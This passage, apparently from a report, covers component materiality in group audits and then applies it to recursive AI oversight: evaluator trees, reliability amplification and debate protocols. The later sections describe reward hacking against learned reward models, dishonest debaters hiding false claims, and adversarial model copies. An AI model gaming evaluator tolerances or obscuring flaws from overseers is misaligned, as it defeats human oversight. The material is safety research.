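ICAEW's 2017 guide uses the example of an invented group with materiality of £200,000 and ten components, seven of them in scope. In the first version of the example, the group auditor sets materiality for each of the seven by judgment. Two components each have 10% of the group's net assets, but the one acquired that year gets £80,000 and the long-standing one gets £90,000. The smallest of the seven has 3% of net assets, and its component materiality is 13% of group materiality. The seven component materialities add up to £580,000, or 2.9 times group materiality.

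In the second version, the audit firm's methodology caps the total at three times group materiality of £200,000, or £600,000. The auditor divides this in proportion to net assets, then adjusts for risk and past experience. The largest component would get £204,000, which is more than group materiality, so the auditor limits it to 90% of group materiality. That should be £180,000, but the guide gives £184,000, which is 92%. The total is £591,000.

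The cap of three equals the benchmark multiple for seven to nine components, although the guide does not derive it. The amounts are component materiality in the older sense, so component auditors work to lower thresholds. If errors are normal and independent, with a 5% risk at each threshold, working to the full amounts in the second version would give a 14% chance that the total error exceeds £200,000. Working to 75% of those amounts reduces the chance to 4.8%. A firm that kept the cap of three after 2022 but applied it directly to component performance materiality would lose this margin.

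More recent guidance relies less on fixed percentages. ICAEW's *Auditing groups* (2025) advises auditors to consider other factors "rather than, or in addition to" standard percentages when they set component performance materiality. These factors include the number of components, past errors, and how far large balances are spread across the group. The article says that more components mean higher aggregation risk and so lower amounts for each component, but it does not say how much lower.

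The Journal of Accountancy's 2014 article on qualitative factors favours lower thresholds for less homogeneous groups but likewise gives no amounts. It adds that the group auditor should take all components into account, including those for which another auditor takes responsibility.

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Group performance materiality at 65% or 75% of materiality | Convention, adjusted for controls and past errors |
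| Reporting threshold at 5% of materiality | Convention |
| Total component materiality of at most three times group materiality | No derivation given, but equal to the benchmark multiple for seven to nine components |
| No component above 90% of group materiality | Convention that keeps the amount below the limit in the standard |
| Lower thresholds when there are more components | Direction follows from probability, amount left to judgment |
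| Lower thresholds for more diverse groups | Judgment, with no estimate of how strongly errors are correlated |

ICAEW's 2017 guide also advises leaving some margin between component thresholds and the limit. Auditors often base group materiality on forecast results and have to lower it if the final results are worse. A component threshold far below the group's may not need to change, but one close to the limit has to be lowered too, and the component auditor may then need to do extra work before the group's reporting deadline.

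### When a subsidiary has its own statutory audit

In ICAEW's first example, the materiality for four components' own statutory audits differs from the amount set by the group auditor. For three of them, the statutory amount is lower. One has statutory materiality of £75,000, compared with the group auditor's £90,000. The component auditors may use the lower figure for both audits, which reduces the total for the group from £610,000 to £580,000. For the fourth component, the statutory amount is £150,000 and the group auditor's is £130,000, so the component auditor has to use £130,000 for the group audit.

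The auditors of NCC Group and Brooks Macdonald likewise used local statutory materiality for some components. A low figure in a disclosed range may therefore reflect the size of a subsidiary's own profit and give little indication of how risky the group auditor thought the subsidiary was.

In the second ICAEW example, the smallest component's materiality under the cap is £24,000, just below its statutory materiality of £25,000. So its auditor has to do slightly more work for the group than local law requires, even though the component has only 3% of the group's net assets.

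Statutory materiality can exceed materiality for the whole group when losses in some subsidiaries offset profits in others. Suppose a group earns $100 million and its auditor sets materiality at 5% of profit, or $5 million. If one subsidiary earns $160 million and the others lose $60 million in total, the profitable subsidiary's statutory materiality at the same 5% is $8 million. An auditor who used $8 million for the group audit could miss an error that is material to the group accounts.

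EY set materiality for the Vodafone parent company's own accounts at €588 million, about 1.5% of the parent's equity and more than twice the group's €270 million. In the same year, it used performance materiality of €43 million for the parent's balances that feed into the consolidated accounts, so the larger threshold was more than 13 times the smaller.

The two audits also use different thresholds for collecting errors. In another example from the 2017 guide, group materiality is £200,000 and component auditors must report uncorrected errors above £10,000. One component has materiality of £50,000, and its auditor lists all errors above £2,500. The auditor would list an uncorrected error of £9,000 but would not have to report it to the group auditor unless its nature made it important. If ten subsidiaries each had one such overstatement, their auditors would together know of £90,000 in errors,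 45% of group materiality, and the group auditor might know of none. A component auditor who has already made the list for the statutory audit could send its total to the group auditor with little extra work.

Auditors still find this area difficult. Jez Williams, who runs training courses on the revised standard, says in ICAEW's *Group auditing* (2026) that the main topics participants raise include how to calculate component performance materiality and how it interacts with local statutory audits. Williams works mostly with mid-tier firms and has the impression that their technical teams know ICAEW's new guidance but that it is slow to reach the staff who carry out the audits.

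## How audit partners choose thresholds and what inspectors find

Published audit reports give a range of component materiality amounts but very little of the reasoning behind them. Researchers have studied that reasoning by giving auditors a fictional corporate group and comparing their audit plans. Inspectors can look for the reasoning in the files of real audits.

### Partners and managers plan an invented group

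In *Can combining judgment decomposition and notetaking improve group auditors' sensitivity* (2025), Backof, Christensen and colleagues asked 88 audit partners and managers to plan a group audit. The participants came from four national and eight regional firms and averaged 14.5 years of experience, according to a Journal of Accountancy interview with the researchers, *The benefits of a 'decomposed' approach to group audit planning* (2019). One of the four researchers, Steven Glover, also worked on the benchmark multiples.

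The group had seven components. Participants decided which were significant, how much work each significant component needed, and at what materiality. Two components were large enough to count as risky. The case also contained qualitative risks. A qualitative risk is a reason other than size to expect errors, such as a new accounting system or a manager close to missing a profit target. Auditing experts reviewed the case beforehand to confirm that its qualitative risks were significant.

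The researchers had some participants use a holistic approach, the more common one in practice, and weigh all the facts about the components together. The others assessed size and qualitative risk separately, wrote down these judgments, and then made the planning decisions. The published article calls this second method a hybrid because it combines breaking a judgment into parts with taking notes.

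Auditors who used the hybrid method were better at identifying and responding to qualitative risks, and they paid no less attention to size. Auditors using either method planned the same total amount of work, but those using the holistic method put more of it into smaller components. Glover suggested they may have done this to reach a target percentage of the group's figures.

The researchers think size dominates when auditors combine all the factors in their heads. Size comes as a number and the guidance emphasises it, whereas an auditor has to notice a qualitative risk and decide how much it matters. Jaime Schmidt, another of the researchers, told the Journal of Accountancy that practitioners would say they do consider qualitative risks, but that they do so in "a sort of black box". Writing down each risk before deciding keeps it from being overlooked.

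The article's abstract and the interview describe the effect on planning as a whole and give no separate result for component materiality. They therefore don't show whether a partner who used the hybrid method would set a threshold of $1 million or $2 million for a risky subsidiary, or would leave the threshold unchanged and send more staff.

Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about allocating materiality by revenue. Under the 2008 method, the partner starts with an amount based on a component's size and then adjusts it for risk. If auditors tend to underweight qualitative risk, the adjustment will often be too small. A partner could write down the risks at each subsidiary before looking at the calculated amounts, which would take very little effort.

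Every participant planned the same audit, so differences between clients cannot explain the result. But the invented accounts had no hidden errors to find, and the researchers defined a better plan as one that paid more attention to the qualitative risks, so the experiment can't show that such a plan would catch more misstatements. The participants also didn't have to defend a budget or argue with a subsidiary's auditor.

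### Surveys of group audit leaders

Two studies asked auditors about real group audits, but neither studied thresholds as an outcome. Downey and Bedard (2019), in *Coordination and Communication Challenges in Global Group Audits*, surveyed 147 leaders of such audits. In their 2016 draft, some participants described an engagement with significant challenges and others described one with few, and the researchers looked for what distinguished the two. Downey and Westermann (2021), in *Challenging Global Group Audits*, used a survey and interviews with US-based leaders to study the group audit process and the difficulties leaders saw in it.

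The first of these surveys is relevant to an assumption behind the threshold formulas. Leaders were more likely to describe an audit as challenging if the group had a complex structure, with many components and with component auditors who also had to perform a local statutory audit. They were less likely to do so if the component auditors were knowledgeable and had worked on the engagement before. These are associations between auditors' perceptions, and the researchers do not claim that one causes the other.

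The formulas lower each component's threshold as the number of components grows, but they keep the risk of a failed component audit at 5%. That risk may be higher if a group with 50 components is also harder to supervise. The Downey and Bedard draft cites 2013 inspections in which the PCAOB found deficiencies in more than 40% of foreign component auditors' work on group audits. A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the auditor missed a misstatement, but a rate that high suggests that 5% is too low for some of these audits.

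### British inspections

Inspectors had noticed problems with component thresholds before the current standard existed. The 2008 Journal of Accountancy article on benchmark multiples mentioned that inspections and firms' own reviews had found various methods, some of them "potentially troubling", but it did not describe them.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, was more specific in its *Audit Quality Inspections Annual Report 2012/13* (2013). It found insufficient justification of component materiality on "a number of audits", but did not say how many. In some group audits it also saw auditors raise component materiality, which meant fewer components had a full audit. The FRC discussed this among firms' responses to pressure on fees. Such a change can increase aggregation risk in two ways, because the remaining tests are coarser and errors in more components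 can go undetected.

These findings led the FRC to review materiality at the six largest firms. For its *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2013), inspectors looked at the relevant parts of 26 audits. Many files clearly recorded how the auditor had set component materiality, but several either did not or recorded a method that broke the rules.

| Finding on component materiality | Audits |
|---|---|
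| Higher than group materiality | 1 |
| Capped at the lower of group materiality and local statutory materiality | 3 |
| No rationale on file | 2 |
| Component performance materiality called "prudent" although it was the highest the firm allowed | 1 |
| All amounts set by another team in the network, with no evidence that the group auditor knew them | 1 |

Some of the 26 audits may not have been group audits, and the same audit may appear in more than one row, so these counts do not give a failure rate.

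The cap in the second row breaks the rule only when a subsidiary's statutory materiality equals or exceeds group materiality. If group materiality is $5 million, a subsidiary with statutory materiality of $2 million gets $2 million, which is acceptable. A subsidiary with statutory materiality of $8 million gets $5 million, but the standard then in force required less than group materiality.

One group auditor's instructions to component auditors described performance materiality as the level below which misstatements were "inconsequential", a mistake that could be more damaging than a high threshold. Suppose the five subsidiaries in the example each have a performance materiality of $2 million. A component auditor who took the instruction literally could find a $1.5 million error and not report it. If all five did so, the group auditor would not know about $7.5 million in errors, which is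 what the separate reporting threshold exists to prevent.

The FRC also criticised a firm that set a minimum for component materiality as a percentage of group materiality. The FRC did not publish the percentage, but if it were 20% and group materiality were $5 million, component materiality would total at least $5 million across five components, an aggregate multiple of 1. Across fifty components it would total at least $50 million, a multiple of 10, which exceeds the benchmark table's maximum of 6 for that number of components.

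The missing explanations may partly reflect habit. At three of the six firms, every audit in the sample used the highest percentage the firm allowed for performance materiality, and at a fourth firm, more than half did. The FRC found a general lack of explanation for these choices and no evidence of judgment. That finding concerns the threshold for the accounts as a whole, but the current ISA 600 makes the same amount the ceiling for every component.

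### Firms' internal guidance in 2017

The FRC reviewed the subject again four years later in its *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017), which covered 32 audits at eight firms. One audit file set component materiality equal to group materiality, and the same firm's internal monitoring had found a component audited to a threshold above group materiality. The problems that firms reported from their own monitoring also included wrongly calculated or misapplied component materiality.

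The 2013 review had found more cases, but the fall is weak evidence of improvement because the samples differed. The second covered eight firms instead of six and was limited to public-interest entities, a category that includes listed companies, banks and insurers. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality* (2024) warns that, at its sample sizes, year-to-year changes alone cannot give a complete picture of a firm's performance.

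The firms' guidance explains some of the variation between audits.

| Firms | Guidance on component materiality |
|---|---|
| A | 50–95% of overall materiality |
| B | 60–90% of overall materiality |
| C, E and F | Calculated from the component's size and a factor for its risk |
| D, G and H | No amount or range, left to professional judgment |

The FRC considered quantitative guidance good practice and told all firms to include guidance on component materiality. But a range can be as hard to defend as no range. According to the FRC, firms A and B based their ranges on the component's relative size, which is a different measure from the number of components. In the example, the bottom of firm A's range, 50% of group materiality, gives each of five equal subsidiaries $2.5 million, the same amount the benchmark multiple gives. If the group had 20 equal subsidiaries, 50% would still give each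 one $2.5 million, but the total would be $50 million, or 10 times group materiality, compared with a benchmark of 4.5 times.

Component auditors would have tested to an amount below component materiality. If that amount was 75% of component materiality, and errors are independent and normally distributed with a 5% risk that each subsidiary's error exceeds it, the chance that the group's total error exceeds $5 million is 1.9% with five subsidiaries and 24% with 20. An auditor at firm A could have avoided the 24% risk by setting component materiality below the firm's range. None of the firms required auditors to consult the technical department before going above the firm's guidance, even though going above is more dangerous than going below.

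IAS Plus' *FRC publishes the results of its audit quality thematic review on materiality* (2017) reported the FRC's suggestion that standard-setters consider whether auditors needed guidance on component materiality. The FRC blamed the lack of guidance at some firms for inconsistencies within and between firms. The IAASB's 2022 revision only partly addressed this complaint, because it added factors to consider but no amounts.

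These British findings all concern audits under the earlier standard, so they do not show how often auditors now exceed the lower ceiling of group performance materiality.

### French inspections

France's audit regulator, the Haute autorité de l'audit (H2A, 2024), was much harsher about group audits in general in its report on the 2023 inspections. The report covers 47 audits of public-interest entities. In 29 of them, inspectors concluded that the auditor's work did not support the opinion. Group audits were one of several areas with failings.

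H2A lists the main group-audit failings as poor understanding of the group, poor assessment of its risks, and failure to judge whether the auditors of important subsidiaries had done enough. It does not include component thresholds among them. At some banks and insurers, the group auditor had not properly assessed the extent of the component auditors' sampling. Sample size depends partly on the threshold, so a threshold that was too high could have made a sample too small. A component auditor who ignored a suitable threshold could also have tested too small a sample, and the findings don't distinguish between these causes.

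### What an inspection can establish

Neither regulator treats its results as an estimate for all audits. The FRC used a risk model to select listed companies, which brought in many complex groups whose audits are harder than usual. H2A warns that its sample cannot support conclusions about all French audits. The FRC found component materiality above group materiality in one of 26 audits, but this doesn't show that about 4% of all British group audits had the same fault.

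Inspectors also judge mainly what is in the file, though the FRC takes auditors' explanations into account. The partner may have had a good reason for a threshold of $2 million but failed to record it in the file. A threshold that is too high can also have a well-written rationale. Some findings don't need this caution, because an inspector can compare two numbers to see that a component amount is above group materiality.

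British inspectors see only part of a large group's audit. The FRC reviewed how the group auditor planned the audit and evaluated the component auditors' work, but much of the testing took place abroad, outside the FRC's remit. An inspector could therefore see the threshold set for a foreign subsidiary but not check whether the component auditor's samples were large enough for it.

The inspectors also did not test whether the accounts were right. The FRC points out that a poor assessment of an audit does not necessarily mean the accounts were materially wrong.

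### High thresholds and later restatements

A company restates its accounts when it discovers that its published figures were materially wrong. If component thresholds are often too high, some groups should later have to restate because of errors each too small for component auditors to catch. No published study appears to have tested this by linking component thresholds to restatements.

The individual thresholds are in private files, and even with access to them, a simple comparison with restatements could mislead. Careful auditors set lower thresholds for groups they expect to contain more errors, so low thresholds might go with more restatements. Many errors that auditors miss also never come to light, particularly small ones spread over several subsidiaries.

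Restatements from this cause would probably be rare, too. In the example, with independent normal errors, a threshold of $2.5 million leaves about an 8% chance of a material total error, and one of $1.875 million leaves 1.9%. If one in ten of these errors eventually led to a restatement, the restatement rates would be 0.8% and 0.19%. A researcher would need roughly 2,000 similar groups at each threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The FTSE 350, the main index of larger British listed companies, has too few members for such a study.

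The closest evidence concerns materiality for the accounts as a whole. *FRC Quality Inspections and Materiality Judgment*, a study of listed British companies from 2017 to 2022, found that auditors lowered materiality after an inspection. The same offices made similar reductions in audits that had not been inspected. The study found no improvement in audit quality, and the researchers interpret the change as symbolic compliance. Outsiders can measure audit quality only indirectly, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. But the result is consistent with a weakness in all the threshold formulas, which assume that an auditor given a lower threshold will test more.

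## Error tolerances in the theory of recursive AI oversight

People cannot easily judge everything that AI systems produce. Assessing a whole novel takes days, and few people can tell whether a long piece of machine code does what it should. In recursive oversight, other AI systems help with the judging, and people or further AI systems judge that help. The designer of such a scheme, like a group auditor, must decide how much error to allow at each lower level.

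*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) described an early version of recursive oversight called recursive reward modelling. In ordinary reward modelling, a person rates what an AI system does, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the system is trained to score well on those predictions. In the recursive version, the person first trains a simple assistant this way. The assistant helps the person rate a more capable system, which then helps rate the next. To train a system that writes novels, the person might use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess character development. The scheme works only if each assistant's task is easier than writing the novel.

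Leike and colleagues compared the arrangement to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them. They left open whether the mistakes of one generation of assistants lead to larger mistakes in the next, or whether training can dampen them.

### Audit terms for layers of evaluators

Suppose an AI system has written a research paper, and a lead evaluator must decide whether to accept it. Five sub-evaluators each judge one part, such as the data, the statistics or the citations, and each may rely on five sub-evaluators of its own. The terms of a group audit fit this arrangement fairly well.

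| Group audit | Recursive oversight |
|---|---|
| Group materiality | Smallest error in the final evaluation that would change the decision |
| Group performance materiality | Lower amount used for planning, with room for errors no one finds |
| Component performance materiality | Error tolerance of one sub-evaluator |
| Reporting threshold | Smallest error or doubt that a sub-evaluator must pass up |
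| Aggregation risk | Probability that the sub-evaluators' undetected errors together change the decision |
| Component where no one does any work | Aspect of the paper that no sub-evaluator assesses |

Leike and colleagues warned that if no one assesses an aspect, a system in training may change it in any direction, including a harmful one. They suggested having one model propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for what the division leaves out. KPMG had a list of the 542 Unilever components where it did no work, whereas evaluators of a research paper have no list of the aspects nobody has thought of.

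*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a model finishes a subtask and discards its working, errors in that working cannot affect the rest of the task. But the level above loses any sign that the subtask was a close call. Component auditors have to report even corrected errors because these may point to other errors, whereas a sub-evaluator that reports only "correct" or "incorrect" gives the lead evaluator no such clues.

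No published work appears to have applied component materiality to AI oversight, so the mapping is an analogy and not an established method. The nearest work borrows a different idea from auditing, the independence of the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an audit of an AI agent on who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Materiality thresholds do appear in *Frontiers in FinTech* (2026), but in an AI tool that checks company accounts.

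Some reviewers of AI systems overlook aggregation risk. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, found that many of them measure a model's accuracy and treat it as the performance of the whole system around the model.

### How errors grow from level to level

Suppose every evaluator gives a score between 0 and 1. An evaluator at the bottom level works alone, and its score is wrong by at most e. An evaluator one level up relies on b sub-evaluators. It adds an error of up to e of its own and passes on a fraction L of the sum of their errors, so its total error is at most e + bLe. The next level multiplies that total by bL and adds another e. After d levels above the bottom, the error in the final score is at most

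e(1 + bL + (bL)² + … + (bL)^d).

With five sub-evaluators per evaluator and three levels above the bottom, the tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 evaluators. If L = 1, every error reaches the top undiminished, and the bound is 156e. If L = 1/5, as when each evaluator averages the scores it receives, each of the four levels contributes at most e, and the bound is 4e. If the final score may be wrong by at most 0.1, each evaluator may be wrong by at most 0.00064 in the first case and 0.025 in the second.

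| L | bL | Bound at d = 3 | Tolerance for each evaluator | Bound at d = 6 | Tolerance for each evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 156e | 0.00064 | 19,531e | 0.000005 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 15e | 0.0067 | 127e | 0.0008 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4e | 0.025 | 7e | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.9e | 0.053 | 2.0e | 0.050 |

If bL is below 1, the total never exceeds e/(1 − bL), however many levels the tree has, but if bL is above 1, each extra level multiplies the error. The answer to the question Leike and colleagues left open therefore depends on the size of bL. The remedies they mention, such as using several assistants at once or training assistants to look for one another's mistakes, would work by lowering L or e.

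A group audit has L = 1, because a $1 million error in a subsidiary is a $1 million error in the group's profit. With five subsidiaries and one level above them, the bound is 6e. Dividing $5 million by six gives a threshold of about $833,000. This is lower than the $1 million from the arithmetic rule because the formula also allows for errors in the group auditor's work on the consolidation.

The bound of 156e assumes that all the errors are in the same direction. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, as the square-root rule assumes, the multiplier falls to √156, or 12.5, and each evaluator's tolerance rises to 0.008. With averaging, the multiplier falls from 4 to 1.12, and the tolerance is about 0.09.

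In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) proves the L = 1 case for error probabilities. If a tree has N steps and each goes wrong with probability at most δ/N, the whole tree goes wrong with probability at most δ, even if the errors are dependent. For a 10% risk and 156 steps, the limit per step is again 0.00064. To meet this limit, Aksu adds checks at every step and replaces any answer that fails one. A check that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by four. If the first attempt at a step is right 55% of the time, six such checks are enough, provided their errors are independent.

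Without checks, reliability falls quickly. In an example from the same paper, solvers at the bottom are right 55% of the time, and each higher step combines three answers correctly 90% of the time. The result is right 15% of the time after one level and 0.3% after two.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification, another way to stop errors growing. He meant it to accompany a procedure in which many copies of a weak AI system work together as a slower but more capable one. If ten copies each fail 1% of the time and any failure spoils the result, the combination fails almost 10% of the time. Repeating the procedure soon brings the failure rate close to 100%.

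In Christiano's model, a copy of the system behaves well with probability 1 − ε and acts as an adversary with probability ε. To make one decision, three copies discuss the problem and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

With ε at 1%, two or more of the three copies are bad only 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is bad about 2.9% of the time, and whether the vote helps depends on these cases. Choosing at random among the three proposals would select the bad one in a third of them, so the overall failure rate would be about 1%, the same as for a single copy. If the good copies recognise bad proposals well enough that the bad one wins only a tenth of the time, the rate falls to 0.3%. If they always recognise them, it falls to 0.03%.

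Majority voting can greatly reduce the error in a tree of evaluators. Suppose each of the 156 evaluators fails independently 1% of the time, and any failure makes the final verdict wrong. The verdict is then wrong 79% of the time. If three separate copies answer every question below the top, and two working copies always outvote a failed one, the final verdict is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. The error also stops growing with depth. But each copy needs its own sub-evaluators to keep its errors independent of the other two, so the tree now has 3,616 evaluators.

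The proposal assumes that the good copies can agree. If there are 99 acceptable answers and one bad one, and each copy picks a different answer without recognising the others as acceptable, voting cannot reduce the failure rate below 1%. The copies also need similar abilities, since a bad copy that is much more capable than the good ones could win them over. In a task with many steps, the copies have to build a shared plan as they go, because the copy whose first move wins the vote may later fail, leaving the other two with a plan they cannot continue.

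Arguing and voting also leave each copy less time for the problem, which reduces its capability. According to Christiano, the scheme works only if combining copies adds more capability, for a given loss of reliability, than voting sacrifices to restore that reliability. He considered this plausible but uncertain.

A more basic limit is that the model spreads failures evenly over inputs. On a question that almost every copy gets wrong, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. Christiano treated this as a separate problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula, borrowed from reliability engineering, for the part of the failure rate that voting cannot remove. If an AI system and its auditors share a flaw that makes all of them miss a fault with probability γ, the fault escapes with probability at least γ, however many auditors there are. So if half of a 1% failure rate comes from flaws that all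 copies share, voting cannot bring the rate below 0.5%.

Christiano also noted a case in which rare failures do little harm even without a vote. If an evaluator fails 1% of the time while scoring actions for a system in training, the average reward for an action changes by only about 0.01, so a very bad action should still score worse than a good one. This corresponds to averaging in the error formula, and it helps only if the failures do not concentrate on the actions the system prefers.

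### Prover-estimator debate

In AI debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person judges which is right. The debaters break a large claim into smaller ones until they reach one that the person can check directly. A dishonest debater can exploit this by dividing a false claim so that no one can find the false part.

A debate over whether a large number is prime illustrates what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but no published method finds them in a practical time. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into five ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of the five claims is false but cannot tell which. If the opponent picks a range at random, the dishonest debater divides it into five smaller ranges, and the search usually ends in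 a range without a factor.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw. The prover answers the question and divides it into subclaims, and the estimator only assigns them probabilities. The prover chooses one subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. In the last round, a human settles the remaining small claim. The prover earns a reward when it correctly names the direction of an error in the estimator's probabilities.

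In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the five claims a probability of 80%. The prover does not know where the factor is either, so it will usually pick a range without one, where the estimate is off by only 0.2. If the prover divides that range in the same way, the next error is about 0.04. A prover that cannot locate the flaw in its own argument therefore earns very little reward.

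However, the estimator can also attack a true argument by slightly lowering the probabilities of many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guard against this with a condition called stability. A division into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold no matter how the errors coincide.

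The number ρ replaces bL in the error-growth formula. If the sub-evaluators' verdicts are each wrong with probability at most E, the evaluator above them is wrong with probability at most e + ρE. For yes-or-no verdicts, ρ can be worked out from the rule that combines them. The table assumes three levels above the bottom, the same ρ throughout the tree and a 10% limit on the risk of a wrong final verdict.

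| How the conclusion depends on five subclaims | ρ | Bound on final risk | Tolerance for each evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must hold, and all do | 5 | 156e | 0.00064 |
| Most must hold, and three do | 3 | 40e | 0.0025 |
| Most must hold, and four do | 2 | 15e | 0.0067 |
| Most must hold, and all five do | 1.67 | 10e | 0.0099 |
| One must hold, and all five do | 1 | 4e | 0.025 |

ρ cannot fall below 1 if the subanswers can change the conclusion at all. Suppose the subanswers that matter all fail together 2% of the time. The conclusion then fails 2% of the time too. A score can shrink the errors beneath it by giving them little weight, but a chain of yes-or-no verdicts cannot do so in the worst case. Someone has to find and correct the errors, or repeat the work independently.

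An auditor would recognise the unstable cases. If a group's known uncorrected errors total $4.9 million against materiality of $5 million, one more undetected overstatement of $200,000 could make a clean opinion wrong. With known errors of only $1 million, it would take twenty such overstatements.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable division into subclaims it can solve earns at least a known minimum, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator, not much more powerful than the prover, that keeps the prover's average reward below what honesty would earn. Because only the first result requires stability, a correct but unstable argument may lose, which makes the method less useful but not less safe. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, since every step must hold, and the paper suggests leaving them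 to proof-checking software.

The claim of "not much more powerful" depends on keeping the number of subclaims small. The limit on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists, and training would still have to find it. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so a dishonest answer to any one question may go unpunished.

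The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim given the others. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the error and corrected it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own. The corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Sampling instead of checking everything

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a successor that the same three researchers wrote with Brown-Cohen, keeps the stability condition but simplifies the debate. The first debater divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater first checks whether the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, as measured by the same ρ. If it is, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on the ones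 that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge.

In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. If the first debater says that two thirds of the papers do, but the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly labelled as support. A paper picked at random from those two thirds then has at least a one in four chance of being mislabelled, which corresponds to ρ = 4. If the first debater says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false label could reverse the result. The second debater would have to check all 50, so the argument fails under the rules even if it is true.

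Over d rounds, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is at least one in 64, so 191 separate debates give at least a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Checking every branch of a tree with 99 subclaims at each step would take about 970,000 human judgments. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it has access only to human judgments and not to how people arrive at them.

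The arithmetic is nearly the same as in monetary-unit sampling, where the auditor tests about 3R/T items. With revenue R of $320 million and a threshold T of $5 million, that is 192 items. In both cases, sampling works only because a good deal must be wrong before the conclusion is false. If a single invented dollar made the accounts materially wrong, the auditor would have to check every dollar.

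This is a considerable improvement over prover-estimator debate because the guarantee now holds for each individual question, and honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. These incentives should also make training more stable.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar condition without a second debater. They doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable systems, one of them truthful. In one of their two settings, a person can spot-check a single system's work if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. If the result depends on every answer, the person has to check all of them. They argue that such a result would mean little anyway, since people make mistakes, and suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

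*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits of the debate the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. This saves the judge time but does not relax the limits on how reliable each answer must be.

### Where the parallel breaks down

Unlike errors in monetary amounts, which can cancel, wrong verdicts offset each other only by luck. Suppose a research paper is acceptable only if its data and citations are both sound. The data are faulty, but one sub-evaluator passes them, and another wrongly rejects the citations. The lead evaluator correctly rejects the paper but for the wrong reason, so the system that wrote it learns to change its citations and keep its faulty data.

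Money also gives auditors a common unit for errors. A reviewer of an AI-written program may find a slow function, a misleading comment and a security hole, but has no such unit for comparing them. Scoring them all from 0 to 1 only hides the weights that someone chose. Measuring the probability of any error avoids that choice but treats the comment and the security hole alike. An evaluator could set a separate, much stricter tolerance for security holes, just as the PCAOB requires lower materiality for some accounts. A single figure such as 0.025 makes sense only for errors that people are willing to trade against one another.

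The most serious difference is that training an AI system to raise its score tends to produce whatever errors its evaluators tolerate, even if the system has no concept of a threshold. Most subsidiaries do not know their auditor's threshold and do not want to misstate their accounts by just under that amount. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which a system was trained against a fixed reward model. The predicted score kept rising while the real score in the game collapsed. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites a more recent case in which a judge passed more and more of a model's answers although the answers had not become more accurate.

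With averaging and a tolerance of 0.025 for each of the 156 evaluators, independent random errors would put the final score off by about 0.028. A system that found the tolerated error in every evaluator, always in its own favour, would raise that to the full 0.1. It is therefore prudent to use the worst-case sum when setting tolerances for evaluators of a system in training. The equivalent in a group audit is dividing materiality by the number of components, which is over-auditing when subsidiaries are honest and their errors independent, but would be prudent if the group's chief executive were directing a fraud.

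Auditors make some of their tests unpredictable because of the risk of fraud, and the random choice of subclaims in the debate designed by Li and colleagues has a similar effect. Leike and colleagues recommend updating the reward model with new human ratings throughout training, so that people can correct a loophole after the system finds it. Neither measure helps with conduct that breaks no rule. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can answer honestly, stay within the task and still use the debate to disclose information it should not.

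## Measured error accumulation in layered AI systems

The error-growth formula predicts how errors accumulate in a tree of evaluators from how often each one errs and how much of its error the next level passes on. Voting formulas also require the rate at which several evaluators err together. Researchers have measured some of these quantities, in some experiments on evaluators, which judge work, and in others on agents, which do it. An error rate from one kind of experiment may not hold in the other, because solving a puzzle and judging someone else's solution are different skills.

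### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early large experiment at OpenAI, in which versions of the language model GPT-3 were trained to summarise whole novels. The model could read only about 1,500 words at a time, so software cut each book into passages, about 200 on average. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on, usually through three further levels, until one summary was left.

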